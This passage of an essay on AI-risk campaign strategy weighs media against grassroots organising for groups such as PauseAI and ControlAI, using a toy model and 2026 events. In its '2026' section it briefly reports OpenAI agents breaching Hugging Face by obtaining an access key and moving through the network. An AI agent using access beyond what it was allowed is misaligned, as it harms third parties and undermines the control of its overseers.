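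Others have spoken up without any obvious push from voters. In February 2026 Hunt, a peer, urged Britain to lead an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. On 19 November Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, led a debate on regulating advanced AI, the first in the Commons chamber according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. It is unclear whether ControlAI had any part in that debate.

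So the objection is too strong if it means that signatories do nothing, but more convincing if it means that they do little when they have something to lose. Only 11 MPs supported the amendment, about a quarter as many as had signed the statement, and it never came to a vote. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November without government support. By contrast, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's leaders in October 2011 to vote for a referendum on the EU, a cause with a large public following.

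A campaign also loses supporters when politicians lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection because its supporters come from several parties, and those in the House of Lords don't face elections. Not facing elections also makes peers harder for organisers to influence, so briefing may be the better way to reach them, whatever works best on MPs.

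## How should short timelines and sudden events change the split?

A campaign should keep shifting money between media and organising, towards whichever gains more from the next dollar, until the returns are equal. If the next $10,000 would win 20 active supporters through organising and five through video, the campaign should fund organising until the easy recruits run out and it wins no more supporters per dollar than video. No AI-risk group knows either figure, but a simple model can show which facts would determine the best split.

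### A model of active constituents

In the simplest version of the model:

active constituents = population × share concerned × share of the concerned who are organised

Suppose a country has 260 million adults, roughly as many as the United States, and 60% of them are concerned about AI, which is close to what polls find. If 0.01% of those concerned belong to an organised group (an invented figure), the country has 15,600 active constituents, or about 36 for each of its 435 congressional districts.

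The concerned share can't double because it is already 60% of adults. Even persuading every adult would raise the total only to 26,000. Doubling the organised share to 0.02% would raise the total to 31,200, and that share could double many more times.

The organised share has room to double, but that favours organising only if raising it is cheap enough. Because the two shares are multiplied together, the next dollar should go wherever it raises one of them by the larger percentage. Suppose $1 million spent on media would raise the concerned share from 60% to 63%, a relative increase of 5%, while the same amount spent on organising would raise the organised share from 0.01% to 0.0102%, a relative increase of 2%. The campaign should then spend the money on media.

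Including salience in the model can also reverse the result. Suppose organisers can recruit only the 4% of adults who rank AI first or second among national problems. The starting total stays at 15,600 if 0.15% of these people are organised. News or films might double the 4%. The table shows three invented cases in which a campaign has $10 million to spend and half the money buys half the increase.

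| What $10 million would do | All on media | All on organising | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media raise the concerned share from 60% to 66%; organisers double the organised share | 17,160 | 31,200 | 24,570 |
| Media double the share who rank AI highly, from 4% to 8%; organisers raise the organised share by half | 31,200 | 23,400 | 29,250 |
| Media double the share who rank AI highly; organisers double the organised share | 31,200 | 31,200 | 35,100 |

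In the last case splitting the money is best, because the organisers have more willing people to recruit from.

All three cases assume that local groups can absorb everyone who wants to join. PauseAI says it can't absorb them all. If that is right, it should spend its next dollar on training, even when media could double salience cheaply. People who began to care last week are probably also harder to organise than people who have worried for years.

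### How fast does each method work?

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration, started in late January 2026. By 12 February its organisers reported more than 17,000 sign-ups, and one Instagram post had over 36 million views, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. PauseAI had taken two years to reach about 600 members. But signing up to QuitGPT only meant promising to stop using ChatGPT, or saying you already had, and ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users.

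Pull the Plug launched in the same month and had about 300 members by October. It got attention much faster than it got members. Formosa Deportiva reports that a video of a member climbing on a chair at a London AI conference and denouncing the people running the technology drew 153,000 likes, which is about 500 for each member.

Attention like this fades, as concern about gun policy did after the Uvalde shooting. Suppose interest in AI halves every month after a shock, and a new chapter takes six months to get going. Less than 2% of the interest would be left by the time the chapter was ready, whereas an existing chapter could start recruiting in the first week. But trained people can shorten the delay. Da Rui and Fournes report that attendees of PauseAI's February 2026 conference in Brussels founded a Belgian chapter within weeks.

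Some people who follow AI closely think even a few months is a long time to wait. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Rodriguez, in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, warns that we may reach a point of no return in 12 to 18 months.

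Short timelines change the split less than one might expect. If we treat Christiano's figure as a one-in-three chance each year that it becomes too late for campaigning to matter, a result that arrives in a month keeps about 97% of its value, and one that arrives in two years keeps 44%. So a two-year wait roughly halves the value of organising, which would reverse a close decision but not one in which organising was ten times better.

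The same figure gives a test for PauseAI's recursive organising. Waiting a year reduces the value by a third, so training is worth the delay only if it makes the movement more than 50% larger by the end of the year. A chapter growing by 20% a year should send its members to lobby now.

Forecasts like these have often been wrong, so campaigners also need a plan for a slower future. *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback when things take longer. A group that spent everything on adverts this winter would have no fallback. For organisers, the main risk is that money comes too late. Gates thinks more funding would be useful within weeks rather than months, because moving money takes time and getting results from it takes more.

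### Could PauseAI build a movement in two years?

Fournes was more than 80% confident that PauseAI could do it in under two years with ten times its resources, or about $2 million a year.

To grow as much as its budget, its membership would have to double about every seven months. To keep up that pace if four in ten organisers left each year, each organiser would have to train about two and a half new ones annually. PauseAI has grown more slowly than that, from chapters in 13 countries in mid-2025 to campaign groups in 17 by October 2026. These figures don't measure growth within countries, which has been quick in France.

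Its members have cost at most about $1,000 each, ignoring unpaid work. At that price, $4 million over two years would add 4,000 members. In the Big Ask, 130,000 people in Britain asked their MPs for a climate law before the government announced one. To match that, even if all 4,000 new members lived in Britain, each would have to get more than 30 other people to write to their MPs.

Other movements have grown this fast. In two years, the nuclear freeze campaign went from 62 towns in western Massachusetts to ballots covering a third of American voters, and the Tea Party spread about as quickly. But both movements began with a public that already felt strongly, and many of their volunteers already belonged to churches, peace groups or political networks. PauseAI also wants its movement to be aligned, so it will have to forgo some growth.

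Da Rui and Fournes write in the same post that reaching critical mass in two to three years requires a broad movement that appeals across the political mainstream. That is longer than "under two years", and PauseAI doesn't yet have such a movement. Tenfold funding would probably produce a much larger PauseAI, but the chance that it would be large enough to move governments in two years is closer to 50% than to 80%.

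### Must the organisation exist before the crisis?

In 1961 some of the Freedom Riders, who had challenged segregation on southern buses, spoke in Chicago to a far larger crowd than the local organisers expected. One organiser, Nicholas von Hoffman, told his boss, Saul Alinsky, that they should abandon their usual slow methods because this was "the moment of the whirlwind". Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016) adopts the phrase for a period after a dramatic event when far more people suddenly want to take part than any organisation could have recruited.

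The Englers think activists can prepare for such moments, and sometimes help cause them, by training people to act without waiting for permission. Da Rui and Fournes go further and conclude that only a movement already built and ready can turn the surge into a change of policy. By mid-2026 PauseAI had a first version of a rapid-response system and had used it once, to message volunteers about the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

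Many examples point the other way. Moms Demand Action began the day after the Sandy Hook shooting. The students who survived the 2018 Parkland shooting had no organisation, yet in less than four weeks Florida's Republican government passed a gun law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, despite the NRA's opposition. Donors who expect the same to happen with AI could save their money until after the disaster.

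In Florida, though, the students had help from people who were already organised, including volunteers from Moms Demand Action. New groups seem to be good at supplying many supporters and sympathetic spokespeople, but they are less likely to have a draft law or to know which legislators are undecided. If so, a small core of experienced people may be all that has to exist beforehand, and that is much cheaper to fund than a mass movement.

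The opportunity created by a sudden event can also outlast the news coverage, so a campaign that begins afterwards can still win. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which damaged trust in food regulators across Europe. The first large shipments of genetically modified American soya arrived that autumn, and established groups such as Greenpeace campaigned against them. By 1999, about three years after the scare, European governments had stopped approving new GM crops, and they did not start again until 2004.

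Those campaigners had governments on their side. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, written when AI protests were just beginning, concluded that a pause would be hard to get in the short run because the protesters lacked political allies. The protesters now have some allies, including Bernie Sanders and Alex Sobel, but none of them runs a government.

### What happened in 2026?

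Two sudden events in 2026 tested these ideas. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the agents obtained an access key and moved deeper into the company's network, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026). Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test rather than anything new about the AI. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after which the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace.

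| | Before | After the July breach | After Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI volunteer sign-ups per week | About 50 | About 100 | 681 in the first week |
| Attention | Earlier resignations got limited coverage | News all summer about AI companies losing control of agents | Over 170 million views of his post |
| Calls for restraint | Mostly from campaigners and some researchers | 1,224 AI company employees ask the US government to help develop ways to slow AI | Company heads and more politicians join in |

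The sign-up figures come from Formosa Deportiva. A Croatian report, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, credits the same figures to the Guardian. The employees' request is in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the view count is in Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

Nobody in the movement seems to have predicted which warning would spread. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and others had quit with similar warnings. It suggests that Coxon's may have done so much better because AI had just solved a famous mathematical problem, the breach was recent, and the technology had visibly improved. Another possibility is a preference cascade, in which people who have worried in private speak up once they hear others do so. Years of books and videos may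 have created much of that private worry, but nobody measured it well enough to tell.

The second shock raised AI's salience. The Democratic pollster David Shor said it had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, according to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Existing groups used the moment. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week Coxon resigned, which a group founded that week could hardly have done. Nate Soares, who had struggled for years to get lawmakers' attention, arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came by to ask questions. According to the same article, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky had persuaded Representative Greg Casar before the crisis. Casar was ready to respond when it came.

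The case for new groups is weaker so far. Pull the Plug's recent recruits include people alarmed by the summer's news, but the group was founded months before the breach. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about a century old, had one of the largest reported increases, with its supporter list growing from 400 to 4,000. But its supporters are campaigning about data centres and may have little interest in superintelligence. A group formed in September could also still be too small for reporters to notice.

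Coxon's post didn't ask readers to do anything, and few of them joined a group. PauseAI got about 580 more sign-ups that week than in a typical week after the breach, or one extra sign-up for every 300,000 views. Some viewers will have joined other groups, and many were presumably Americans, for whom PauseAI has no chapter. PauseAI hasn't published how many of the 681 people who signed up stayed, and turnout at its London march in November was not obviously higher than in February.

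Donations are even harder to trace. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main pro-AI election fund, received no new donations in the quarter that ended in September, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. That quarter included both shocks. But Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million and may not have needed more, and it's unclear how much of the safety funds' money came in because of the news. Election funds also spend heavily on advertising, so this money did little for organisers.

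The surge also didn't lead quickly to binding limits. The US House began a seven-week recess soon after Coxon resigned, and Understanding AI said any AI law was unlikely to pass before the new year. President Trump wanted the companies to police themselves. The events of 2026 therefore support part of the Englers' argument, since groups that existed before the surge got the meetings and most of the known recruits. They don't yet show that these groups could turn meetings and recruits into policy.

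The figures also suggest that money for a surge is better spent on organisers than on adverts. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said that handing out flyers in Brixton had never been so easy, with someone coming up to talk every few minutes, and Fournes said many existing volunteers were offering far more of their time. An organiser's hour was therefore worth more than usual. An advert that week would have bought attention that the news was already providing for free, while an extra person could have helped phone the 681 applicants. A group can't hire and train that person in a week, so it needs the money earlier, or it needs to keep a reserve and a list of former volunteers who can help at short notice.

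### Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, who spent decades in the American civil rights, peace and anti-nuclear movements, offered a reason not to choose between methods at all. In *Doing Democracy* (2001) he argued that a successful movement needs people in four roles:

- Citizens show that the movement stands for values most people hold, which makes it harder to dismiss as extreme.
- Rebels protest and disrupt, and force the public to notice a problem.
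- Change agents educate and organise the majority.
- Reformers work with legislatures, courts and officials to turn demands into law.

Each role can go wrong. Rebels can become so attached to defiance that they alienate the public, and reformers can get so close to officials that they end up accepting a worthless compromise. People in the other roles can correct these mistakes, so groups that dislike each other's methods may still need each other.

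Moyer also divided a movement's life into eight stages, and different roles matter most at different times. Rebels are prominent when an event makes the issue famous. Afterwards many activists decide they have failed, because the crowds have shrunk and the policy hasn't changed. Moyer thought change agents could often start winning over the majority at this point, with reformers becoming more important as laws came within reach. If AI-risk campaigning entered the rebels' period in September 2026, organisers should expect some disappointment in 2027 and keep going.

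Moyer's four roles are a useful argument against relying on a single method, but a donor can't use them to decide how to divide $1 million. The AI-risk movement already has all four, so the donor needs to know which would benefit most from more money. Moyer's idea that movements stall when a role is missing suggests funding the weakest role, but every group can argue that its own role is the weakest. The roles are also so broad that almost any movement could be said to have all four, including many that lost.

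PauseAI has trouble applying the scheme consistently. Da Rui and Fournes write that every niche needs the others, and they count radical activists, who widen the range of acceptable ideas, as one of the niches. But Fournes told a reporter that direct action of the kind Pull the Plug favours was "extremely counterproductive" and would help the AI companies. He may well be right, but then he has to say how much the movement would lose if nobody funded radical activists, and the scheme was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

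Da Rui and Fournes recognise that PauseAI could take money from better work. They say they would watch whether its donations come from the same pool as other valuable projects and whether its cost per result rises as it grows. If PauseAI were crowding out such work, it could scale back, hand tasks to others or merge. A donor could test this by asking PauseAI, ControlAI and a video maker what each would do with another $100,000, and which of the other two should get the money instead.
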